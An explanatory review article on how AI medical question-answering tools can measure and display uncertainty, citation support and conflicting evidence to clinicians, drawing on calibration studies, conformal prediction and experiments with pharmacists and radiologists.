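# How automated medical answers should show clinicians their uncertainty, sources and conflicting evidence

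## What can be uncertain in an automated medical answer?

An automated medical answer is a computer program's written reply to a clinical question, such as which drug to give, at what dose, or whether a finding needs a scan. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists type the question in everyday language. Tools built for them usually return a source-linked answer, which cites the articles and guidelines it is supposedly based on. OpenEvidence, a popular tool in the United States, is free to verified health professionals and carries advertising.

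Clinicians have long had more questions than they have time to answer. Around 2000, John Ely and colleagues observed 103 family physicians at work and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The physicians looked for an answer to 36% of them, spent less than two minutes on average, and used a computer ten times in total. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a post on a family physician's blog, compares those findings with a 2022 study of 31 generalists. In that study, online references could answer 93% of questions, but 32% took more than five minutes, which is too slow with a patient in the room.

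AI tools may shorten the search, and physicians have adopted them quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew 1,692 respondents early in the year, over 80% used some form of AI professionally. Nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. But a clinician who receives a finished paragraph skips the reading that would have shown how solid the evidence was, so the answer itself has to show any doubt that reading would have raised.

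### From question to citation

Systems that link their answers to sources usually use retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches a collection of documents, and a large language model then writes the answer from the passages retrieved. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text.

An automated answer starts with the clinician's question, and anything left out of it (kidney function, a pregnancy, the country) is missing from every later step. Software then compares the question with an index of passages, which are short excerpts from journal articles, guidelines and drug information, and ranks them by how closely they match. It cannot find a document outside the collection, however important that document is. The system passes the top-ranked passages to the model, sometimes after filtering out irrelevant ones, and the model uses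 some and ignores others. The model writes the answer word by word, using both the passages and what it learned in training, and a reader cannot tell from the prose which of the two a sentence came from. In some systems the model adds citations as it writes, while in others a separate program adds them afterwards by matching finished sentences to passages.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how often retrieved passages were relevant and how well models used them. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and broke expert answers into 1,924 essential facts. Eighteen medical experts checked whether the retrieved passages contained those facts. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained at least one, and for 31% of the questions none did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released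 in 2024, cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. With retrieval, the factuality of its whole responses fell from 68% to 62%.

Those rates come from older models and a plain search method, so they can't be taken as the error rates of today's products. Kim and colleagues raised average accuracy over plain retrieval for all nine models they tried by rewriting the question before the search and filtering the passages after it. For the two strongest models, though, even this improved version was no better than using no retrieval. The underlying problem is less likely to become outdated. A model can still write an answer after a failed search, and that answer can look just as finished as one written after a successful search.

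### Five doubts about one answer

Suppose a family physician asks the tool how many days of antibiotics a 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection needs. It returns: "Three days are enough. Longer courses cure no more women and cause more side effects." The answer cites one trial and one guideline. The case, the answer, both documents and the variations that follow are invented.

The first uncertainty is whether the answer is correct, meaning that an expert with the whole literature at hand would give the same one. The model may have confused two drugs or used outdated information. Displayed confidence usually concerns this uncertainty. It can be any number, word, colour or bar that shows how likely the answer is to be correct. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

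A citation supports a statement if the cited text contains the information needed to establish it, which is a separate matter from whether the statement is true. If the cited trial compared two antibiotics, each given for three days, it cannot show anything about longer courses, though three days might still be the correct advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 95.2% of the GPT-4o statements that cited an irrelevant passage were factual, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it held any fact essential to the question, which is slightly different from testing whether it supports the particular sentence. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, at 85.3% against 94.0%. So when the model is strong, a bad citation is a weak sign that the statement is false, but it still leaves the clinician with nothing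 to check the statement against.

Conversely, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, reported that the platform avoided fabricated citations but made errors of interpretation where the citations were accurate.

Even when the model cites the right trial and summarises it accurately, the conclusion can be shaky. Suppose the trial compared three days of treatment with seven and found equal cure rates, but enrolled only 60 women, a third of whom dropped out. The doubt here concerns the certainty of evidence, which is how sure one can be, given the existing studies, that an estimated effect is close to the truth. A larger trial would reduce this doubt, but a better model would not.

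Sources can also disagree. A second guideline panel might advise seven days for women over 65, perhaps because its members read the same trials but worried more about relapse than about side effects. The physician will not learn of this if the search missed the second guideline or the model left it out. A small test by two librarians shows how much one search can miss. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, put the same question about cervical screening to the platform's long-report function on 15 April and again on 13 May 2026. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. The second list reached a year further back, so new publications cannot explain all of the additions. UpToDate, a reference work with named authors, listed 74 references on the same topic. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a reader of the April report could not have known what the May report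 would add.

Last, the answer may not fit this patient. The trial may have enrolled only women under 50, or she may have failing kidneys or have had the same infection a month ago. The physician knows her history, but the tool has only what the physician typed. The answer may also not fit the country where the physician practices. Martyniuk and McNeil found that the default answers often assumed a practitioner in the United States, and 12 of the 13 references in the April report were American.

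A single score doesn't show which of these kinds of uncertainty is present, and each calls for a different next step. For example, a tool might show "70%" beside its advice on antibiotics. If the figure is low because the model may have misread the trial, the physician should open the trial. If it is low because the trial was tiny, opening it achieves little, and it is better to treat for three days and arrange a follow-up call. If it is low because the trial is a poor fit for the patient, the physician should go back to the patient's record.

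A single probability that three days is the best choice for this woman would account for all five doubts, and it might help the physician most, since the physician has to act. But the tool rarely has the facts about the patient that it would need to compute it. And sometimes the correct answer is "nobody knows whether three days are enough". A model can be almost certain of that statement because the evidence is so weak, so a single confidence bar would have to show both high confidence in the statement and low confidence that three days are enough.

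Physicians' ratings of accuracy and clinical utility can also differ. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence. They did not know which system had written which answer, and they judged accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness separately. The study scored each model by its wins minus losses as a percentage of comparisons. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were nearly level on accuracy, at −1.5% and −2.1%, but 17 points apart on clinical utility, at −13.7% and +3.5%.

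OpenEvidence came first on all five axes, but this result calls for some caution. The company generated and emailed the surveys. In the main analysis, the graders saw the text of the answers without the citations, which makes their verdict on source quality hard to interpret. Graders agreed least on verifiability, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 100% is perfect) of 9%, against 23% to 38% for the other axes.

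### Who asks, and about what

The doubts that matter most in practice depend on what clinicians ask. The largest body of data on this comes from a study of OpenEvidence use from January 2024 to June 2026, which Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. The study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and about 271 million questions, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period, and physicians within ten years of graduation were heavily over-represented.

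Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions. The rest included general knowledge, searches for guidelines, teaching material and paperwork such as insurance appeals. *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an article on the Austrian health site gesund.at, breaks down physicians' queries further, with 33.1% about treatment and management, 14.1% about drug information and 13.9% about diagnosis. The antibiotics example is therefore close to typical. However, *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss physician's commentary, notes that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions, so the reliability of advice on treatments and doses is largely unknown. Feng and colleagues' benchmark narrows that gap, since treatment and toxicity formed its largest theme, but it records which answer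 physicians preferred, not how many doses were wrong.

Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, depending on the specialty. For surgeons, 70% concerned nonsurgical topics. The 88% figure is for emergency medicine and is probably inflated, because emergency physicians treat complaints from every field, so sorting questions by specialty puts most of theirs in other fields.

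Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. Patel and colleagues used a language model to classify 38.8 million of the queries. They did not assess whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, and they could not tell whether a question was asked during a visit or while preparing for one or studying. Jeannot notes that 90% of users came back from one month to the next, but such figures measure engagement, which "is not evidence of patient benefit," according to the editorial published alongside the study.

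The mix of questions may also differ on other tools. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of AI searches on another medical reference tool were about diagnoses. The two tools may attract different questions, or the two research teams may have sorted similar questions differently.

### When the clinician follows a wrong answer

Help is most useful to clinicians on questions outside their own specialty, but Nonalgorithmic observes that these are also the questions on which they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. Jeannot connects this with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore advice that is right. A display that makes them more suspicious of all answers will reduce the first error and increase the second, so researchers need to measure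 the two separately.

Reliance on AI can be measured by having clinicians decide alone first, then again after seeing the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer, among those where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician kept their original answer, among those where it was right and the AI was wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 decisions under two ways of displaying the same AI answers.

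| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end, display A | Right in the end, display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 70 cases. Both displays raise this to 80, so a study that reported only average accuracy would find no difference between them. With display A, relative AI reliance is 90% (18 of 20) and relative self-reliance is only 20% (2 of 10). The clinicians correct 18 wrong decisions but change eight right ones to wrong, and the net gain in accuracy doesn't show those eight errors. With display B, the figures are 50% and 100%. No patient gets a wrong decision in place of a right one, but ten whom the AI could have helped do not get that help.

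The difference matters because errors rarely do equal damage, and the balance also shifts with the kind of case. Suppose the same clinicians move to a field where the AI is weaker and could correct them in 10 cases and mislead them in 20. Unaided, they now make 80 right decisions. If their habits stay the same, display A lowers that to 73 (60 + 9 + 4), while display B raises it to 85 (60 + 5 + 20). One could have predicted this from the two reliance measures in the first field, but not from the average.

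Both measures require a known right answer and a first decision made without the AI. They suit vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written cases rather than real patients. They suit ordinary practice less well, because a physician who asks the AI before forming a view has made no first decision.

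## Can a model's confidence in a medical answer be measured?

Researchers can check a confidence figure only against questions whose right answers they already know, so most of the evidence comes from exam questions and written cases. Developers can get the figure in three main ways: by asking the model to rate its confidence, by reading the probabilities it computes while generating the answer, or by having it answer the same question several times and checking how much the answers agree.

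### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) uses a common two-step version. The model answers the question, then is shown both the question and its answer and asked to rate the answer's certainty from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes one short extra request. But the rating is also generated text, and it may not track accuracy at all. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

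One measure of a model's confidence comes from its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the model's confidence. This adds almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for OpenAI's GPT-5.

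In free text, the average token probability also depends on how words are split into tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, anticholinergic toxicity, which a model wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but after that the other four were nearly certain. The average probability was 0.754, mostly because the rest of the spelling was predictable once the model had written "Ant".

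Sampling means putting the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and measuring how far the answers agree. In free text the agreement has to be in meaning, since "three days" and "a 3-day course" are the same advice. A program, often another language model, therefore groups the answers by meaning before counting them. The simplest score is the share of answers in the largest group. Entropy, a measure of spread, also takes account of how the remaining answers scatter. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, turned it into a score from 0 to 1:

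score = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that chose option i, and k is the number of options. Suppose a question has five options and the model answers it five times. The most common answer has a 60% share in both AAABB and AAABC, but AAABC has a lower entropy score (0.41 versus 0.58) because its answers are more scattered.

Sampling a model's answer repeatedly is slow and expensive. In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer a case once and almost half an hour to answer it 20 times, and it used 20 times as many tokens. About ten samples were enough for stable results. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the cost.

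Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree also fails when a model is consistently wrong. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. If flu was the most common of these in the training data, a model may answer "flu" every time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports an extreme case on closed questions about medical images. Repeated answers from Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, agreed so completely that its average confidence rounded to 100%, yet it was right only 80.3% of the time, and the level of agreement could not be used to tell which answers were wrong.

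Source-linked answers can also be consistent but wrong. If the search returns the wrong trial, ten answers written from that trial will probably agree. To catch this, a tool would have to repeat the search too, perhaps with the question reworded.

### Calibration, discrimination and the cost of silence

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and is right 70 times. The usual measure of such a mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

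ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share that were right and conf is the average stated confidence. In this example all the answers fall into one bin, so ECE = (100/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

The developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by printing "70%" where the tool now prints "90%". A physician would then know to expect 30 wrong answers in 100, but would not know which answers were wrong.

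Discrimination is how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A tool that shows the same confidence for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, however high or low that confidence is.

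Another tool might also be right 70 times in 100 and average 90% confidence. It states 95% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% for the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20, the same as before. Its AUROC, however, is 0.74, which matters a lot if the developer withholds answers below some confidence threshold.

| Stated confidence | Threshold for showing an answer | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
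|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 80% | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 90% for all | 95% | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 95% for half, 85% for half | 90% | 50 | 5 | 25 |

With the uniform score, a threshold can only show every answer or none. With the varied score, it removes 25 of the 30 errors and lowers the error rate among the answers shown from 30% to 10%, but it also hides 25 right answers. How much that matters depends on what physicians do when they see no answer. Looking up the guideline takes a few minutes, but physicians who guess will get some of those 25 cases wrong. Boie and colleagues therefore conclude that no single threshold suits every use.

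A model that answers only when it is most confident can withhold many correct answers. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, read token probabilities from two small open models. One, Qwen2.5-7B, got 43.9% of 2,816 English exam questions wrong. When it answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell to 9.8%. By these figures, it would have withheld about 1,070 of its roughly 1,580 correct answers.

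Mariya also shows that a developer can easily achieve a low calibration error. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which the developer fits on questions with known answers. It removed 82% to 93% of the error. Jais, the other model, ended with an excellent-looking ECE of 0.042 in both languages, but its AUROC was 0.60 in English and 0.58 in Arabic, not much better than chance. The scaling had moved its confidence on almost every question close to its low average accuracy. A vendor who advertises only calibration error could therefore be selling a model whose confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

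### What the medical tests found

Older models stated almost as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 licensing-exam questions from internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. They had GPT-4 reword each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965 without testing any new medical knowledge. For each question, the models had to divide 100% confidence among the options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, with 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Qwen2-7B, which got fewer than half the questions right, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

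Newer models are better calibrated, at least on exam questions. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. The error also varied by specialty, with averages across the models ranging from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

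These figures are less impressive than they look because Claude and GPT-5 got about 90% of the questions right. A program that reported 90% confidence in every answer would have had about the same calibration error, or a lower one.

Much of the improvement disappears on harder cases. Han and colleagues tested models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's quiz pages, each with images and a line or two of history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 49% of its first answers right, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.340, more than five times its figure on Boie's exam questions. GPT-5's ECE was 0.176, almost three times its own figure on the exam questions. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so difficulty may not explain all of the change. Still, anyone who chose Claude for its calibration on the exam questions would have been badly misled by its stated confidence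 on the ultrasound cases.

The same study compared stated confidence with agreement over 20 samples and with a hybrid score that multiplies the share of samples choosing an option by those samples' average stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Share of samples that agree | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
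| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With only 94 cases, each figure could be off by about 0.1, and the methods differ clearly only for Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence was nearly useless while agreement worked fairly well. The hybrid scored best for three of the four models, but Han and colleagues devised it on these same cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

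Research on earlier models mostly favoured sampling several answers over asking the model to state its confidence, but that ranking is no longer reliable. Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of computing confidence on 583 cases in which Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 wrote a diagnosis in free text. Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses best on two of the three datasets, and sampling did best on the third. The same method and model could also perform very differently on different datasets. Token entropy with Llama-3.1 had an AUROC of 0.766 on exam cases but 0.501, about chance, on synthetic consultations.

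*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated or token confidence works better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. The newest models in these medical tests came out in late 2025 and already have successors. With newer models too, developers will probably need to test a method on their own model and their own users' questions, because no result so far has transferred reliably.

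### When the case is incomplete

Clinicians often leave details out of a question, and a useful confidence figure should drop when they do. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether it does, using five models and 500 exam questions. They first added warnings to the questions, such as that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, and neither did accuracy, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions. The researchers count the steady confidence as a failure, but a well-calibrated model's confidence should stay about the same when its accuracy does. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the questions without warnings, answering 82.8% correctly with an average confidence of 80.9%.

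GPT-5 did much worse when the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". It chose this option in only 19.2% of cases and otherwise picked an answer that was certain to be wrong. Its average confidence fell, but only to 69.1%, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600. GPT-4o chose the option in 38.2% of cases, but 42.8% of all its answers were wrong and given with a confidence above 80%, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.

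The test is a little unfair, because the question still contained everything needed to work out the deleted answer, so a model could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. But this does not justify the models' high confidence in the options they chose instead. The test also showed that two ways of measuring confidence that need little computation can give very different results. Llama-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, while its token probabilities implied 28%.

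Ren and colleagues showed models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 100% of the information in real patient cases, asking for a diagnosis each time. As GPT-4.1 received more information, its stated confidence and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. This result is more encouraging than that of the deleted-option test, but each correlation is based on only six averages. Stated confidence can closely track average accuracy and still be a poor guide to whether the particular diagnosis a physician is reading is wrong.

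A confidence figure for a single diagnosis also leaves out the alternatives. Rao, Esmail and colleagues took 21 models through 29 written cases step by step, three times each (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). Given all the facts, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But their failure rate often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the symptoms.

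The scoring behind that rate was strict, since one missing or extra condition made the whole answer a failure. In the study's regression of question-level accuracy, the two steps differed by about 21 percentage points. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, and the models might list possible conditions better with them on. The study did not collect confidence scores, but its results mean that a tool could show a justified 90% confidence in a final diagnosis and still be poor at listing what else to rule out.

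Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms expected with a proposed diagnosis and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model proposes appendicitis. MedConf gives this diagnosis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because decisive signs are missing. On the synthetic consultations with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods. The list of marked symptoms may be more useful to a physician than the score, because it shows what to ask about or examine next.

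A tool can also ask the clinician for more context. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues that encourages models to do this. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question 97% of the time, up from under 8%, though so far only on written cases.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

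Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single score. The set is built to contain the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. The method can use almost any of the confidence figures described above, even badly calibrated ones.

Suppose a developer has 99 questions about treatment length with known answers. For each question, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a larger value means the model did worse. The developer then takes the 90th smallest value, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that value is 0.80, the tool keeps every option for a new question that has a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%. If the model gives 60% to three days, 25% to five, 10% to seven and 5% to fourteen, the tool shows "three or five days".

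The guarantee holds for any model, however weak, provided the new questions resemble the 99 old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new questions together would make no difference. In Mariya's tests at a 90% target, actual coverage was never more than 0.6 percentage points off. But the sets from Qwen2.5-7B contained 2.5 of the four English options on average, and for a quarter of the questions they contained all four, so they ruled nothing out. Stronger models should meet the same target with smaller sets.

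The guarantee is also an average over all questions, and coverage for some groups of questions can fall well short of it. When Qwen's set contained only one option, which is when a physician would be most inclined to trust it, that option was right 86.7% of the time. Coverage by subject ranged from 81% to 96%.

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, found a wider gap with real patient records. They asked GPT-4o to predict from first-day notes whether intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital, and sampled 30 responses per patient. The prediction sets included the true outcome for 90.4% of patients overall, but for 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of those who survived. The researchers had balanced the two groups, but only 19.3% of patients in the full cohort died. If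 coverage within each group stayed the same, overall coverage in that cohort would be 0.193 × 99.7% + 0.807 × 81.1%, or about 85%, below the 90% the developer would have promised. Recalibrating on the real mix of patients would restore overall coverage to 90%, but it would not necessarily close the gap between the groups.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that every option in a set is plausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets from three image classifiers with several experts' labels for the same cells. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often added unlikely ones. A physician who reads a set as a differential diagnosis may order tests for conditions that no expert would have considered. An ordinary written answer has no fixed list of options, so a developer would have to sample several answers and group them by meaning before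 building a set.

### What a tool could truthfully display

A tool might print "90% confident" below the earlier advice to treat a bladder infection for three days. If the number is the model's own rating, the physician learns little more than what the model wrote when asked to rate its confidence.

To show the probability that an answer is right, a developer needs experts to grade the tool's answers to several hundred real questions of the same kind. Those answers must come from the current version of the tool, with its document search running. The display could then read, with invented numbers: "Of 400 antibiotic questions that scored this high, reviewers judged 352 answers correct (88%)." The margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 400 questions but about 10 with 40, so separate figures for small specialties quickly become too imprecise to use. The grades go out of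 date whenever the developer changes the model or the document collection.

A developer without such a record can still state how often repeated answers agree, as in "Nine of ten repeated answers recommended three days." The tool can also point out that the question did not mention kidney function. If the tool withholds answers below a threshold, the developer can publish how many correct answers are withheld as a result. None of these displays needs a percentage beside the advice, and whether a percentage helps still has to be tested in experiments with clinicians.

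The wording should also describe only what the graders checked. If they marked an answer correct because it matched the current guideline, the 88% refers only to agreement with that guideline, which may rest on a trial of 60 women.

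## Does a displayed confidence score change clinicians' decisions?

A displayed confidence score can change how much clinicians agree with an AI and how long they take to decide, but there is little evidence that it makes their decisions more accurate. The experiments are few and small, and the AI in them classified pills, scans or heart tracings, so the results are only a partial guide to designing written answers.

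### The experiments so far

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which at least 30 health professionals made decisions with AI. Of 5,850 articles, 45 qualified, and only two tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. One, from 2019, concerned electrocardiograms, and the other, from 2024, used chest X-rays. In the 2019 study, seeing an algorithm's certainty index improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the index was very high, possibly because of automation bias.

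There are probably more such studies, because Jackson and colleagues rejected 222 articles for having too few participants. Their cutoff of 30 participants would have excluded a study of breast ultrasound by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In that study, 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, judged whether images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They completed five rounds of ten images, always in the same order. They had no AI in the first round and saw only its diagnosis in the second. The third round added the AI's probability for each of the three diagnoses, the fourth marked where the tumour was, and the fifth marked areas of high and low confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues called a score high if the top probability was at least 90% and low otherwise, and compared both with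 the second round, which showed no score. The AI was right 81% of the time overall.

The most detailed results come from 30 US pharmacists who checked filled medicine bottles on a screen. Each compared 200 photographs of bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected the fill, with AI advice for 100 bottles and without it for the other 100. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw advice as four marks showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and dividing line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the AI's uncertainty. The software ran each photograph through the model 50 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and plotted the 50 probabilities. A single green peak meant the runs agreed on a high probability, while a flat spread of colours indicated uncertainty.

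Three papers report this one experiment. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) covers accuracy and speed. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses eye movements, and *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analyses trust. Two of the full titles include the words "randomized controlled trial", so a reader could easily mistake those papers for separate trials that confirm each other.

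The pharmacists' AI identified 98.46% of pills correctly in ordinary testing. For the experiment, the researchers selected images so that it would make more mistakes, and its advice to accept or reject was right for 82% of bottles. After each bottle, the software showed the pharmacists whether they had decided correctly. Clinicians rarely get such prompt feedback in practice, so they would find it harder to learn when to heed a score.

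### Accuracy and agreement

The table shows the share of correct decisions in the pharmacist experiment. The pharmacists checked a different set of bottles without AI, so the first column of percentages is only a rough baseline.

| AI's advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a correct fill | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
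| Reject a wrong fill | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a wrong fill | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists did slightly better with either kind of AI advice than without it, but those who saw the histogram were right a little less often than those who saw plain advice. Per 100 bottles, the histogram group made three fewer correct decisions than the plain-advice group when the AI correctly accepted a fill, and almost two more across the other three kinds of case.

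Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a misfilled bottle. That result is very fragile because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. Each group of 15 made 30 decisions, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions versus 23. Kim and colleagues also report that the histogram showed high certainty when the AI wrongly accepted a fill, so pharmacists could not have used it to spot these bottles.

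If the histogram did help with these two bottles, it probably helped by making pharmacists more cautious in general, which is how Lester and colleagues explain the overall pattern. The histogram group rejected 5.9% of the correct fills that the AI had accepted, even though the histogram was solid green every time, while the plain-advice group rejected 0.8%. Lester and colleagues think the extra caution is worthwhile because an unnecessary second check does less harm than the wrong medicine. But 24% of the bottles in the experiment were misfilled, far more than in a real pharmacy. If pharmacists behaved the same way at work, then for every 1,000 correct fills that the AI accepted, they would reject 59 with the histogram and 8 with plain advice. Without AI they would reject 54, so the histogram's main effect would be to cancel the time that plain advice saves on correct fills.

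In the breast ultrasound study, a low confidence score reduced clinicians' agreement with the AI by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with a diagnosis shown without a score (p = 0.005). A high score raised agreement by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.121). Lower agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong, and Rezaeian and colleagues did not analyse right and wrong advice separately.

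Their result for accuracy is harder to interpret. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with a high score, which was statistically significant (p = 0.020), and by 8.7 points with a low score, which was not (p = 0.675). These figures imply a standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the estimate, of about 0.6 percentage points for high scores and 21 for low scores, a more than thirtyfold difference. For trust, agreement and time, the standard errors for high and low scores differ by only about 5%. The table probably has either the two accuracy effects or their p-values swapped. If so, the 8.7-point drop was the significant one, but it could have occurred with either high or low scores.

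The drop must have occurred when the AI showed high confidence scores for the study to be evidence that confident AI misleads clinicians. Even then, tiredness, practice or harder images could explain some of the change, because the clinicians saw the scored images in later rounds than the unscored ones, and the two sets contained different images.

Neither experiment can measure relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, because participants did not record their own decisions before seeing the AI's. The pharmacist table comes closest because it reports good and bad advice separately.

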